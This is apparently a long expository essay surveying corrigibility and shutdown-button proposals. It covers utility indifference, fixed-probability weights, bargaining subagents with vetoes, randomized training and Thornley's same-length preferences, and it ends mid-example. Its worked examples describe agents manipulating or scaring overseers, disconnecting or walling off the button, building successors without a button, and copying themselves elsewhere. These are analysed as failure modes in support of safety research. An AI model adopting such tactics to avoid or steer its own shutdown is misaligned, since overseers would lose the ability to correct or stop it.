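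Suppose people try to press the button half the time, and if it fails they bomb the agent, succeeding in 80% of cases. U_N is 0 if a bombing succeeds and 10 otherwise. With the button forced up, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 6. If it can psychologically manipulate people so that they would never resort to bombs, and doing so lowers U_N by 1, it expects 9 instead. If shutdown is worth 4 and the agent gives this expectation and shutdown equal weight, manipulation raises its score from 5 to 6.5.

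With the die set at one in a thousand, people would face a stuck button they wanted to press in only one run out of 2,000. But the agent can't see the die, so it manipulates people in every run. It has no reason to disable the button and may leave it working, but it undermines everything people would fall back on if the button failed.

A commenter made a similar point about Armstrong's explosives in 2010. An AI that plans as if the explosives will never go off would still avoid alarming the person with the detonator, who might call the power station or have another button that the AI doesn't know about. The commenter expected the AI to appear entirely cooperative until it was strong enough to survive anything people could do, and by then ignoring the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong answered that ignoring them might make some difference, since the AI might disable the other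 countermeasures first and give people time to react. He conceded that the explosives weren't an ideal example, and suggested that indifference might be more useful elsewhere, such as in making a question-answering system indifferent to the content of its answers.

Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but judged this brittle and unrealistic. People would find the instruction hard to follow, because they would have to leave a machine running after they had decided to stop it.

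In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong describes this as a general problem with indifference. His method makes the AI indifferent between a world where people change its goal and a world where they try and fail. In the second world, people try again, shut the AI down in some other way, or panic because something extremely unlikely has just happened.

The designers could also intervene one step earlier, on the person's decision instead of the button, as *Human Control* does by forcing the human's request. People then never push a stuck button, so they don't have that reason to use a bomb. The agent must instead predict how people would behave if they saw every reason to stop it and somehow didn't ask. If they would still cut the power a minute later, the agent has the same motive as before. Whether the problem goes away depends on how much of the human response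 the designers include in the event they fix.

### Warnings the agent ignores

Cutting the button off from its causes has a further price. The agent can no longer use those causes to tell what is coming.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and the other two combinations are worth nothing. A sensible agent would make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5.

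An agent with equal weights on interventions gives the same weight to the button being forced to be pressed as to it being forced not to be. The coin flip is not evidence of either intervention. However the coin lands, a paperclip scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a staple scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent makes a paperclip.

| Plan | Value after heads | Value after tails | True average | Score with interventions |
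|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The last two rows have the same score, although one plan always makes the right product and the other always makes the wrong one. When the button is forced, the coin is irrelevant, so matching the product to it is no better than mismatching. The agent would be willing to base its choice on the coin only if the two products were equally valuable, and even then it would have no reason to prefer doing so.

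Weighting the conditional expectations equally would give the sensible plan its full 2.5, provided the agent chose the whole plan before seeing the coin. The same weighting would also have rewarded the agent for wiring the button to the lottery. In both cases the button is correlated with a chance event, and the agent gains by making its payoff correlate with both. An intervention removes that gain whether the agent created the correlation or merely noticed it.

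One reply to this example was that the agent is doing what its designers asked. The coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers want the agent to ignore effects that occur through the button, so it should ignore the coin. This describes the rule correctly but is less convincing as a defence of it, because designers mainly want the agent to leave the button alone, and the agent can look at the coin without touching the button.

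The person who devised the example wanted an agent that could react to signs of an approaching shutdown without trying to influence it. Ideally, an AI that saw people preparing to shut it down would conclude that its goal was probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown early, before it did more damage. Taylor reportedly knew of a version that reacts to such signs, but it wasn't reflectively consistent.

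The cauldron-filling AI will ignore a hand moving towards its stop button and switch off only when the button goes down. Suppose an agent operates a crane, and its designers have put a weight of 0.01 on a press. Lowering the load loses 1 under U_N and prevents a loss of 50 under U_S if somebody presses the button while the load is in the air. The agent scores the precaution at 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49 and leaves the load hanging. The score is the same when the operator's finger is an inch from the button. A large enough weight would make the agent lower the load, but it would do so whether or not anybody was near the button.

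Taylor attributed the bad bets and the resistance to the same cause. The agent ignores nearly all the actual probability, and what remains gives it odd beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. These beliefs also make it disregard the coin. Taylor thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that uses neither a causal counterfactual nor a rare event that imitates one, but was unsure whether any exists.

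### How rare the event can be

The button is more reliable when the random event is rarer. If the event's probability ε is one in a thousand, the die blocks a needed press about as often as mediocre equipment fails. If ε is one in a trillion, the die would probably never block a needed press in the lifetime of the project. The size of ε doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, so there seems to be no reason not to make it even smaller.

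A related design relies on a rare random event, so nobody needs to build a mechanism for it. Somebody sends the agent the signal "ON", and the agent's actions affect its utility only if random thermal motion overwrites the signal on the way, which might have a probability of 2^−100, or about 10^−30. If "ON" arrives, it is almost certainly the original signal. But the agent acts as if thermal motion replaced it with an identical "ON", because only then do its actions affect its utility.

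In a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post, Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can produce strange beliefs. An agent that can imagine sceptical hypotheses, such as that its whole environment is a simulation, gives them a little probability. These hypotheses normally make no difference, but they can dominate the agent's beliefs once it conditions on an event that almost never happens in the ordinary world.

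Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a billion to being in a simulation whose operators make the rare event happen half the time. If the event has a probability of one in a thousand in the ordinary world, then even after conditioning on it, the agent thinks it has only about one chance in two million of being in the simulation. If the event has a probability of one in a trillion, the figures are

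P(simulation | event) ≈ (10^−9 × 0.5) / (10^−9 × 0.5 + 10^−12) ≈ 0.998

The agent now plans almost entirely for life in a simulation, and does whatever it thinks would serve its goals there. At 2^−100, it gives the ordinary world almost no weight. Independence also fails, because the agent's beliefs about the device depend on which world it thinks it is in, even if the device is independent of everything in the ordinary world.

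Christiano concluded that the event's probability cannot safely go below some limit. Designers could try to avoid this limit by giving the AI an extremely confident model of the world, with no room for sceptical hypotheses, but he thought that would quickly get weird.

He also warned that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on what people would do in cases that almost never arise. If a button that is supposed to work 99.999999% of the time fails, they will probably panic and turn off the machine some other way. Nobody has experienced such a failure, so the agent has to guess how people would react, and its guess affects everything it does on ordinary days.

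Christiano thought it generally better to condition on events that are reasonably likely, and that this might cause no problem for some uses. For a shutdown button, it means accepting more failures. If one signal in ten got lost, people would have seen it happen and would know to press again. An agent that planned for lost signals would then be planning for a familiar situation, but also for people who press again, and each press would still have a one in ten chance of failing to stop it.

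## Taking the fixed probability from the agent's behaviour or from a bargain

An agent that plans with interventions gains nothing by making presses depend on its luck, but its designers still have to decide how much weight to give a forced press. Armstrong's version in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* needs an outside assumption about how the agent will behave, which may be badly wrong. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's rule takes the weight from the agent's own behaviour.

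Olah had the idea, and Taylor helped to formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Their opening example is the program that calculates an agent's reward. An agent that ignores any effect through this program will try to earn reward from the program as it stands, and has no incentive to rewrite the program to give more.

For the button, let d be the agent's policy, which gives each available plan a probability. The policy leads to a press with some probability P(press | d), and the agent scores every plan with that number held constant:

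V_d(a) = P(no press | d) × E(U_N | a, do(no press)) + P(press | d) × E(U_S | a, do(press))

A policy d is a solution if it uses only plans with the highest V_d, meaning that no other plan would do better with the press probability held at the value d produces.

Taylor illustrates the definition with four plans:

| Plan | Does the button go down? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed | True utility |
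|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make nine | No | 9 | 0 | 9 |

None of these plans is a solution on its own. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button up the agent would do better to make ten paperclips. If it always makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and with the button down it would do better to shut down at once. The agent also does worse by pressing the button itself than by shutting down at once, and worse by destroying the button than by making ten paperclips.

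The agent therefore has to randomise. If the chance of a press is p, shutting down scores 10p and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.5, so the solution is to choose between the two plans by tossing a fair coin.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists. Suppose the agent makes paperclips with probability x and otherwise shuts down, so the chance of a press is also x. Its best reply is to make paperclips with probability 1 if x is below one half and with probability 0 if x is above it. At exactly one half, every probability is a best reply. Plotted against x, the best reply drops vertically from 1 to 0 at one half, so it must cross the diagonal where the reply equals x. An agent that couldn't randomise would have no solution, because its best reply to x = 0 is 1 and its best reply to x = 1 is 0.

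Kakutani's theorem extends this to any finite number of plans. It applies because any mixture of best plans is also a best reply, and because the graph has no missing points at its edges. Nash used the same theorem to prove that games have equilibria, and a program that finds Nash equilibria can find these solutions too. Taylor expects the calculation to be hard in most practical cases.

### Ten paperclips or none

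The coin toss has a true expected utility of 0, although the rule scores it at 5. If the agent makes paperclips, people press the button and paperclips are worth nothing, while if it shuts down, nobody presses the button and shutting down is worth nothing. One commenter gave a simpler example: the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent gets a utility of 1 only if the two outputs differ. Its utility is always 0, but the rule has it choose at random and scores this at one half.

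A longer game from the same post shows how such a solution works when the agent can watch the button. The game has ten steps, and at each one the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button or shut down for the rest of the game. People press the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. If nobody ever presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, its utility is the number of steps it spends shut down.

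Taylor first suggested making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down. People then press the button half the time, and the policy scores 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5. But the discussion produced a policy that scores higher with the same chance of a press. The agent makes eight paperclips and looks at the button, then shuts down if it is pressed and makes two more if it isn't. This scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the original suggestion wasn't a solution.

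A commenter then worked out the corrected solution. Pressing or destroying the button wastes a step, so the only plans worth considering are to aim for some number of paperclips n and shut down early if the button goes down. Let p be the chance of a press after the eighth paperclip. For n up to 8, the agent has n paperclips if nobody presses and spends 10 − n steps shut down if somebody does. If it aims for nine or ten, a press interrupts it after eight and leaves two steps for shutting down. The scores are

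- n from 0 to 8: (1 − p) × n + p × (10 − n) = 10p + (1 − 2p) × n
- n = 9: (1 − p) × 9 + p × 2 = 9 − 7p
- n = 10: (1 − p) × 10 + p × 2 = 10 − 8p

Aiming for ten beats aiming for nine unless a press is certain, in which case shutting down at once beats both. Shutting down at once is worth 10p and aiming for ten is worth 10 − 8p, so the two are equal at p = 5/9. Below 5/9 the best plan is to aim for ten, which makes a press certain, and above 5/9 it is to shut down at once, which makes a press impossible. The agent can produce a chance of exactly 5/9 only by aiming for ten with probability 5/9 and shutting down at once with probability 4/9.

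At p = 5/9, both plans score 50/9, or about 5.6. Aiming for eight or nine paperclips scores 42/9 or 46/9, so neither is a better reply. But the agent never makes ten paperclips. Whenever it tries, people press after the eighth and it shuts down for the last two steps, which is worth 2. When it shuts down at once, nobody presses and it has made no paperclips, which is worth 0. Its true expected utility is 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 0 = 10/9, or about 1.1.

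| Plan | Probability | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for ten | 5/9 | 10 | 2 | People press, worth 2 |
| Shut down at once | 4/9 | 0 | 10 | Nobody presses, worth 0 |

The agent could have had a utility of 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping, without touching the button. The rule doesn't allow this, because an agent that always stops at seven knows that nobody will press, and with the button held up it would rather make ten. The only good reason to stop at seven is to avoid a press, and the rule was meant to remove that kind of reason. Destroying the button or pressing it straight away would have been worth 9, so the rule does prevent interference, but it greatly reduces the agent's utility.

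Matching the weight to the agent's behaviour corrects some mistakes. If people press 99% of the time whatever the agent does, the agent turns down the losing bet against a press, which it accepted under equal weights. But in the case of the courier and the war, no single plan is a solution, so the agent tosses a coin between the two bad bets, and its true expected payoff is 0.1. The weight is correct on average over this policy but wrong for each plan in it.

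Some games have several solutions. Suppose that overseers leave an agent alone while it works but press its off button if it parks its machines. Working is worth 10 without a press and 0 with one, and parking is worth 4 without a press and 6 with one. An agent that always works expects no press, so working is its best plan (10 against 4), while an agent that always parks expects a press, so parking is its best plan (6 against 0). The definition accepts either policy. If the designers told the agent to pick the solution that scores higher, it would choose to work (10 against 6), and it would then be choosing the probability of a press by how much utility that probability brings.

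### Whether the agent would keep its odds

Olah and Taylor's post ends with a doubt about reflective stability. Some of the policies it lists as solutions keep making paperclips after the button is pressed. Taylor looked for a decision rule that would prevent this, but couldn't find one that was reflectively stable. Letting plans depend on the button, as the calculation with 5/9 does, removes the extra paperclips but not the instability.

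Suppose the agent draws its plan and gets "aim for ten". It then knows that people will press. If it recalculates with p = 1, aiming for ten scores 2 and shutting down at once scores 10, so it changes its mind. But now it knows that nobody will press, and with p = 0 it would rather aim for ten. The agent can carry out the policy only if something stops it from reconsidering after the draw. A player in an ordinary equilibrium doesn't have this problem, because they learn nothing new about what their opponents will do from seeing which move they have drawn.

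Binding the agent for only part of the game changes how likely it is to stop. Suppose it has made seven paperclips and then works out a new solution for the remaining steps. Stopping scores 7 − 4p and continuing scores 10 − 8p, which are equal at p = 3/4. The agent would therefore stop a quarter of the time, although its original plan was to continue.

The agent also has little reason to bind itself to the exact odds. While p stays at 5/9, an agent rewritten to always aim for ten and one rewritten to always shut down both score 50/9. By its own score, the agent therefore loses nothing if it replaces the random draw with either plan. But the press probability would then no longer be 5/9, the value that made the two plans score equally.

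### Two subagents with a veto

Designers could let a negotiation set the weight instead of calculating it. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, divide the agent into two subagents. One plans with the button forced up, maximising E(U_N | do(no press), observations). The other plans with the button forced down, maximising E(U_S | do(press), observations). Both must agree to every action. If either refuses, the machine takes a default action, such as doing nothing. The subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts.

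Suppose the machine is on a building site where a crane has left a load hanging, so doing nothing isn't ideal for either goal. It can build one of three helpers. The table gives each helper's gain over doing nothing, and the weights w on no press for which a fixed-weight rule would choose that helper.

| Helper | Gain under U_N, button forced up | Gain under U_S, button forced down | Chosen when w is |
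|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | −5 | above 0.75 |
| Stops on a press | 8 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Stops on a press and secures the load first | 5 | 4 | below 0.5 |

A designer who set w at 0.9 would get the helper that ignores the button, because it scores 8.5 and the next best scores 7.3. The shutdown subagent would veto that helper, because it scores lower on U_S than doing nothing does, and the subagents would then have to choose between the other two.

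Wentworth and Lorell leave the method of bargaining open. Under one standard method, Nash bargaining, the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains. The product is 8 × 1 = 8 for the second helper and 5 × 4 = 20 for the third, so they build the third. The method can give one party more power by raising its gain to a higher exponent. With exponents of 0.9 for U_N and 0.1 for U_S, the second helper scores about 6.5 and the third about 4.9, so they build the second. Wentworth and Lorell would want the U_N subagent to have most of the power, so that people can see what the machine does when it mostly pursues its ordinary goal.

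The machine that builds the second helper behaves like an agent with a weight between 0.5 and 0.75. Wentworth pointed out in the discussion that the probability of a press the combined machine seems to use mostly reflects the subagents' bargaining power, not the evidence. Designers still influence the weight by assigning that power, but the veto limits how badly the machine can do on either goal.

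### Bargaining without interventions

*Why Not Subagents?*, an earlier post by the same pair, had already raised a problem with building an agent out of subagents. Agents with incomplete preferences have no preference between some outcomes, even when one of them gets slightly better or worse. The post argues that such agents will tend to make contracts or commitments that fill the gaps in their preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies this argument to an agent that has no preference between outcomes with a press and outcomes without one, but prefers some unpressed outcomes to others.

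Suppose that people would press the button in 50 of 100 runs, and that the other 50 would end in 40 poor results and 10 good ones. The agent could commit in advance to causing a press in 30 of the runs that are going badly and preventing a press in 30 that would end well without one. The unpressed runs would then have 10 poor results and 40 good ones. There would still be 50 presses overall, but people would no longer decide when they happen.

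*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) tests a bargain in which neither subagent uses interventions. The machine maximises the expected value of U_N × U_S, where U_N and U_S each lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee obedience, U_S is 0 if the machine disobeys a press of the shutdown button and positive if it obeys. If nobody presses the button, U_S is a constant c.

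Suppose U_N is 0.8 if the machine carries on and 0.3 if it shuts down, and U_S is 1 after an obedient shutdown. Carrying on is then worth 0.8c and shutting down 0.3. With c at 0.5 and an even chance of a press, the machine's expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. If it can cut the chance of a press to 0.1 by doing something that lowers U_N by 0.05, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.36, so it interferes. With c at 0.25, it would prefer a press. It is indifferent only at c = 0.375, and A.H. notes that such a balance would normally be a coincidence.

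Wentworth replied that interventions are the main piece missing from this version, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button. An exchange under Wentworth and Lorell's post shows how. A commenter imagined three equally likely cases. People press the button in the first case and don't in the second, and U_N and U_S are 0 in both. In the third, the machine wins a paperclip lottery and takes control of the button, and U_N is 6 and U_S is −6 whether or not the machine presses it. The subagents must agree in advance what to do with the button if they win.

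| If the machine wins | U_N given no press | U_S given a press | U_N, button forced up | U_S, button forced down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Subagents that condition on the button's state both prefer not to press. Not pressing puts the win among the unpressed cases, where it raises the average for U_N, and keeps it out of the pressed cases, where it would lower the average for U_S. Subagents that use interventions count all three cases either way, so the choice makes no difference to them. The commenter had assumed conditioning and accepted that the trick fails without it.

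### Machines that the agent builds

The veto is meant to ensure that any machines helping the agent also respond to the shutdown button. The shutdown subagent plans as if the button will be pressed, so unlike a utility-indifferent agent, it objects to any helper that would pursue U_N even after a press.

In an argument about Holtman's design, Wentworth proposed a test case in which an agent has to build one of two factories. The first makes petrol cars forever. The second makes petrol cars until somebody presses a button, then switches to electric ones, which is what U_S rewards. Wentworth expected Holtman's agent to prefer the first factory, but a commenter pointed to Holtman's simulations, in which the agent doesn't build shutdown-resistant successors. If both factories cost the same, the two subagents can easily settle on the second. Both factories make equally many petrol cars when the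 button is forced up, but only the second makes electric cars when it is forced down, so the shutdown subagent gains and the other loses nothing.

The subagents have less reason to protect the button. A commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would veto removing the button, and Wentworth confirmed that it wouldn't, because it plans as if the button will be pressed anyway. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the machine wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill the people who operate the button.

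Another commenter expected the subagents to copy themselves onto other computers, since each thinks it will be in charge there. They might leave out whatever carries the signal from the button, if each were certain that the right signal would always arrive. Wentworth welcomed the copying, as long as the copies respect the button. He argued that they would, because each subagent is certain about the button but not about the equipment that reads it, so both want an accurate reading.

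That desire for accuracy could lead the subagents to keep people away from the button. Suppose control of the machine is worth 10 to each subagent, and a camera misreads the button one time in twenty, which gives control to the wrong one. Each subagent then expects 9.5, and would gain 0.5 if they made the reading perfect by locking the button in a vault full of sensors. Neither would see a loss in people no longer being able to reach the button, because one assumes it will be pressed and the other assumes it won't, whatever people do. A commenter who raised this possibility noted that the subagents would worry a lot about people hiding the button from view but not about people being unable to press it.

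### What the subagents would bet on

Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. The U_N subagent is certain there will be no press, so it can offer full control after a press in return for full control if there is none. The shutdown subagent also expects to gain control from this trade and give up nothing. The machine then follows the goal that matches the button's state. The contract has to be binding, because otherwise the loser could still veto the winner's actions.

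This works when people have only one chance to press the button. If they can press it on any of ten days, the subagents might make a contract that depends only on the first day and gives the U_N subagent permanent control if nobody presses the button that day. The shutdown subagent agrees because it is certain that someone will. If nobody does, the machine has no further use for the button and may eventually destroy it.

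For longer periods, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each time the button could first be pressed, and one for the case where it is never pressed. The subagent for day five plans as if the button will stay unpressed for four days and then be pressed on the fifth. It would veto the contract about the first day because it expects to bear the loss.

If the two subagents conditioned on the button's state, they would also disagree about signs of a coming press. Suppose people press the button half the time, and the operator's hand moves towards it before 90% of presses and on 10% of other occasions. The U_N subagent, assuming no press, would expect the hand to move 10% of the time, while the shutdown subagent, assuming a press, would expect it to move 90% of the time. They could agree that the shutdown subagent takes over as soon as the hand moves, and each would expect to be in charge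 90% of the time. The machine would then start preparing to shut down before the press.

When the subagents use interventions, they don't make this bet. Both expect the hand to move half the time, so neither gains by swapping control in one case for control in the other. They disagree only about the button and its effects, such as a siren that sounds after a press. The machine therefore ignores the approaching hand, just as the agent with weights on interventions ignored the coin. Designers could restore the early warning by having the subagents condition instead of intervene, but that would also bring back the deal about the lottery.

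Taylor pointed out that the machine would also lose bets to outsiders who know that people's pushes move the button. Wentworth's first idea for a remedy was to add a third subagent that has ordinary beliefs and cares only about making money on bets inside the machine. When it saw the hand, it would bet on a press until the machine's internal odds were accurate. But this subagent would then profit from a press, and Wentworth had no good argument about whether adding it would give the machine a reason to influence the button.

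### Threats and vetoes

The default action has to be bad enough that both subagents prefer something else. Doing nothing is the obvious default for safety, but the shutdown subagent would then veto everything if U_S simply rewarded inactivity. One commenter suggested adding an action that does nothing and gives the shutdown subagent a small bonus. Another thought choosing the default would be as hard as the original problem.

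A veto also lets each subagent make threats. With the three helpers, the shutdown subagent could announce that it will veto everything except the helper that secures the load, and the U_N subagent could do the same for the faster helper. If both commit to these threats, the machine does nothing and each gets 0. So it is unclear how designers could give one subagent more bargaining power while the other can still block every action. A subagent might also try to destroy its rival, or outwit it if it is much more intelligent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents only negotiate, and list the danger of a breakout among their unsolved problems.

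Each additional subagent adds another veto. One commenter considered an investment that costs 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. The subagent that expects a press at the next step sees only the cost, so it might block the investment even if an early press is very unlikely. Wentworth answered that the subagents have different utility functions, and one that pursues U_S needn't count the cost.

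Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the method from a shutdown button to other instructions, with a subagent for each sequence of instructions that people might send. Ten yes-or-no instructions already make 1,024 sequences. If each subagent had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a plan, all of them would accept only about one plan in 29,000. Their objections wouldn't be independent, though. Subagents for button presses at nearly the same time would want nearly the same things, so a shutdown button may cause less trouble than a long list of unrelated tasks.

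One commenter asked why the machine needs subagents, since a single agent could search for actions that do at least as well as the default under both expectations. This would still protect against helpers that ignore the button, and there would be no subagents to make threats. But both of the remaining helpers on the building site pass that test. To choose between them, the agent needs a rate at which to trade gains under U_N for gains under U_S, so the designers must again set a weight.

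## Training agents to disregard a probability

To use fixed weights, compensation or bargains between subagents, designers must be able to write a decision rule into an agent. Developers usually train AI systems instead. The system acts, a reward function scores the results, and training makes behavior that scored well more likely. Choosing which runs to score can have the same effect as writing in a weight for the shutdown button.

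The risky plan from the earlier example has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and is worth 10 without the fault and 0 with it. The safe plan is worth 9. Overseers stop every faulty run. If the developers discard the stopped runs because they are incomplete, the risky plan's remaining runs all score 10, and training favours it. The developers have then unintentionally put all the weight on the button not being pressed. If they keep the stopped runs and score them 0, the risky plan averages 8 and training favours the safe plan. Training also favours the safe plan if the developers discard stopped runs but a coin toss decides which runs to stop, because the remaining runs then contain faults at the usual rate.

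Training can create a correlation incentive when stops are correlated with the agent's luck and the score gives stopped runs more or less weight than their natural share. Stopping runs at random removes that correlation, at least during training.

### Setting people's wishes at random

*Stop button*, a forum post, proposes a training method of this kind. It gives the AI a utility with two parts, one for the case where people try to stop it and one for the case where nobody does:

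V(a) = E(U_S | a, do(people try to stop it)) + E(U_N | a, do(nobody tries))

This is the rule with equal weights on interventions, except that the designers intervene on what people want instead of on the button.

To teach the AI this goal, developers would train it on runs with modified models of people and randomize whether those people want to stop it. Sometimes they would switch models partway through a run, so that the AI couldn't tell from the start which kind of run it was in. The modelled people would have to use the button as real people do, or the AI might learn to respond only to an unnatural signal. The developers would also have to decide whose wishes count. If any human can stop the AI, it may operate only with the consent of all humanity. If only people nearby can stop it, it's unclear what should happen when nobody is nearby.

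The proposer expected such an AI to leave the button alone, because disabling it would leave the AI worse off in the runs where people want to stop it and would achieve little in the others. The AI might even make the button easier to reach, or build a device that presses it at any clear hint that people want it pressed. It would have no reason to frighten people, because in its training nothing it does affects whether they want to stop it.

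The AI could satisfy both parts of the goal in other ways, though. It could build a second machine that pursues U_N and has no button, then shut itself down on request. A commenter on *Stop button* suggested that the AI could disconnect the button's wires, press the button, and carry on. The proposer added that it could arrange to restart after a shutdown, and answered that the method needs a separate limit on the AI's wider impact.

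### Scaring people to learn which way the coin fell

Nate Soares objected that the AI would have a strong reason to find out quickly which kind of run it was in. For example, it could scare people once it started running and see whether they tried to press the button.

Suppose half the runs are stop runs. Carrying on is worth 10 if the AI knows that nobody will stop it, but 7 if it has to keep both options open all day. Shutting down is worth 4, and scaring people lowers U_N by 1. If frightened people reach for the button at once in stop runs and never in other runs, the AI can scare them to find out which kind of run it is in. Scaring them then scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, compared with 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 for waiting. But if the developers fix the time of every attempt in advance, frightened people reach for the button no sooner than calm ones. The AI then learns nothing by scaring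 them, and doing so scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which is less than waiting.

The proposer replied that they meant the second case. The modification would apply throughout each run, not just when people started to behave in the wrong way, so the training data would contain no sign that the AI's behaviour affects people's wishes. The proposer also admitted mixing up the two models of people when describing the switch.

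Soares then examined the switch itself. Suppose one coin decides what people want at first, and a second coin, tossed at an unknown later time, decides both what they want from then on and which goal counts. In its first few days, the AI would resist shutdown, because the second coin probably hasn't been tossed and might still select U_N. If people behave normally until the second toss, the AI has a reason to keep some of them around as test subjects. It could check whether its actions still affect what they want, and defend itself until they no longer do.

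The proposer's correction counts a run as a stop run if people try to stop the AI at any point in it. Soares found that this could still reward scaring people, and suggested a version that he couldn't immediately break. In this version, the AI is certain that random draws it can't influence determine how strongly people want to stop it at every moment. It follows U_S if that wish ever passes a threshold, and U_N otherwise. Soares called this progress, but was uneasy about an AI that has to believe or assume something false. Anyone could win money from it by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it does something scary.

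He compared it with an idea known at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, in which a hidden variable outside the physical world determines whether the AI should shut down. Once someone presses the button, the AI acts as if the variable is true, though it doesn't regard the button as evidence about the variable. In the forum version, the AI does regard the button as evidence, so it has a reason to keep the button working. But that version also requires the AI to believe falsely that its own actions can't affect the button, and Soares thought this belief more likely to break.

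### When people start to react

Soares also objected to the training. An AI that has only met people whose wishes don't depend on its behaviour will eventually meet people whose wishes do, and he expected its good behaviour to lapse at that point. The proposer's follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, credits this objection to So8res, Soares's username.

Soares argued that an intelligent system would look for an explanation of why people never reacted to it during training. Ordinary cause and effect would explain everything else it saw, so it would infer that something was interfering with the people. After deployment, it would see their wishes change right after its actions and correctly conclude that it could influence which goal applied. It would then again have a reason to manipulate them wherever the two goals differed in value.

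The proposer doubted that an exception would be such a problem for a neural network. Networks have plenty of room for extra connections, so one could learn how people generally behave and also learn a "blocker" that cancels this knowledge when it bears on stopping the AI. The proposer later conceded that they had underestimated the objection, but thought it mattered less for a stop button because, if everything works, the AI shuts down soon after someone tries to stop it and so never encounters situations very different from those in training.

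Neither of them discussed lotteries, but the same gap affects correlation. When developers set people's wishes at random, learning that people want to stop the AI has the same implications as forcing them to want it. An agent that plans by conditioning therefore earns the same reward in every training run as one that plans by intervening, and the developers can't tell from training which one they have. No device can tie people's wishes to a lottery during training, but one can after deployment, and only the agent that conditions has a reason to build it.

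### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley's 2025 proposal trains the agent to have no preference about how long it runs, without addressing people's wishes. Thornley defines preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until shutdown and its length is the number of time steps.

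A money-making agent with such preferences always takes $3 over $2 if both runs last an hour. It picks at random between $2 in a one-hour run and $3 in a two-hour run, and it would still do so if the longer run paid $3,000.

Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would also decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because in the real world no option guarantees a length. Resisting might make a long run 99% likely and allowing shutdown might make it 1% likely, but a long run and a short run are both possible either way. A competent agent never assigns zero probability to any length, because no later evidence could raise it again.

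To cover these uncertain choices, Thornley adds the condition that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one more likely. Someone who is happy with any flavour of free ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks the flavour. With POST and some further assumptions, this implies Neutrality, meaning that if one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent picks it whatever the probabilities are. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips has the option to give one up to make early shutdown less likely.

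| Option | Paperclips, early shutdown | Paperclips, late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

Resisting produces more paperclips on average, but allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns, so a neutral agent allows it.

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Investing is worse for a short run and better for a long one. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, makes the agent add up its expected utility for each length and choose the option with the highest total:

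V(a) = Σ E(U | a, length l)

The sum runs over all possible lengths. Investing totals 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar totals 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

This rule also puts constant weights on conditional expectations, but the variable whose probability it holds fixed is the length of the run. The designers set the weights by choosing the scale of utility at each length. If $1 in a short run counts for as much as 50 cents in a long one, the agent plans as if short runs were half as likely as long ones. Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, Thornley's needn't believe anything false, because it can know exactly how its actions affect shutdown and still ignore those effects.

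### Ending unlucky runs early

Because Neutrality+ averages separately over short and long runs, it can reward an agent for changing which outcomes fall in each. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of winning $10 and otherwise gets nothing. People shut it down early half the time, whatever the result, and a longer run earns nothing extra. Before the draw, the agent can build a helper that gets people to shut the agent down early after a loss. The helper has no effect on winning runs and fails in 10 of every 900 losing runs. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs, with equal weights on the two lengths.

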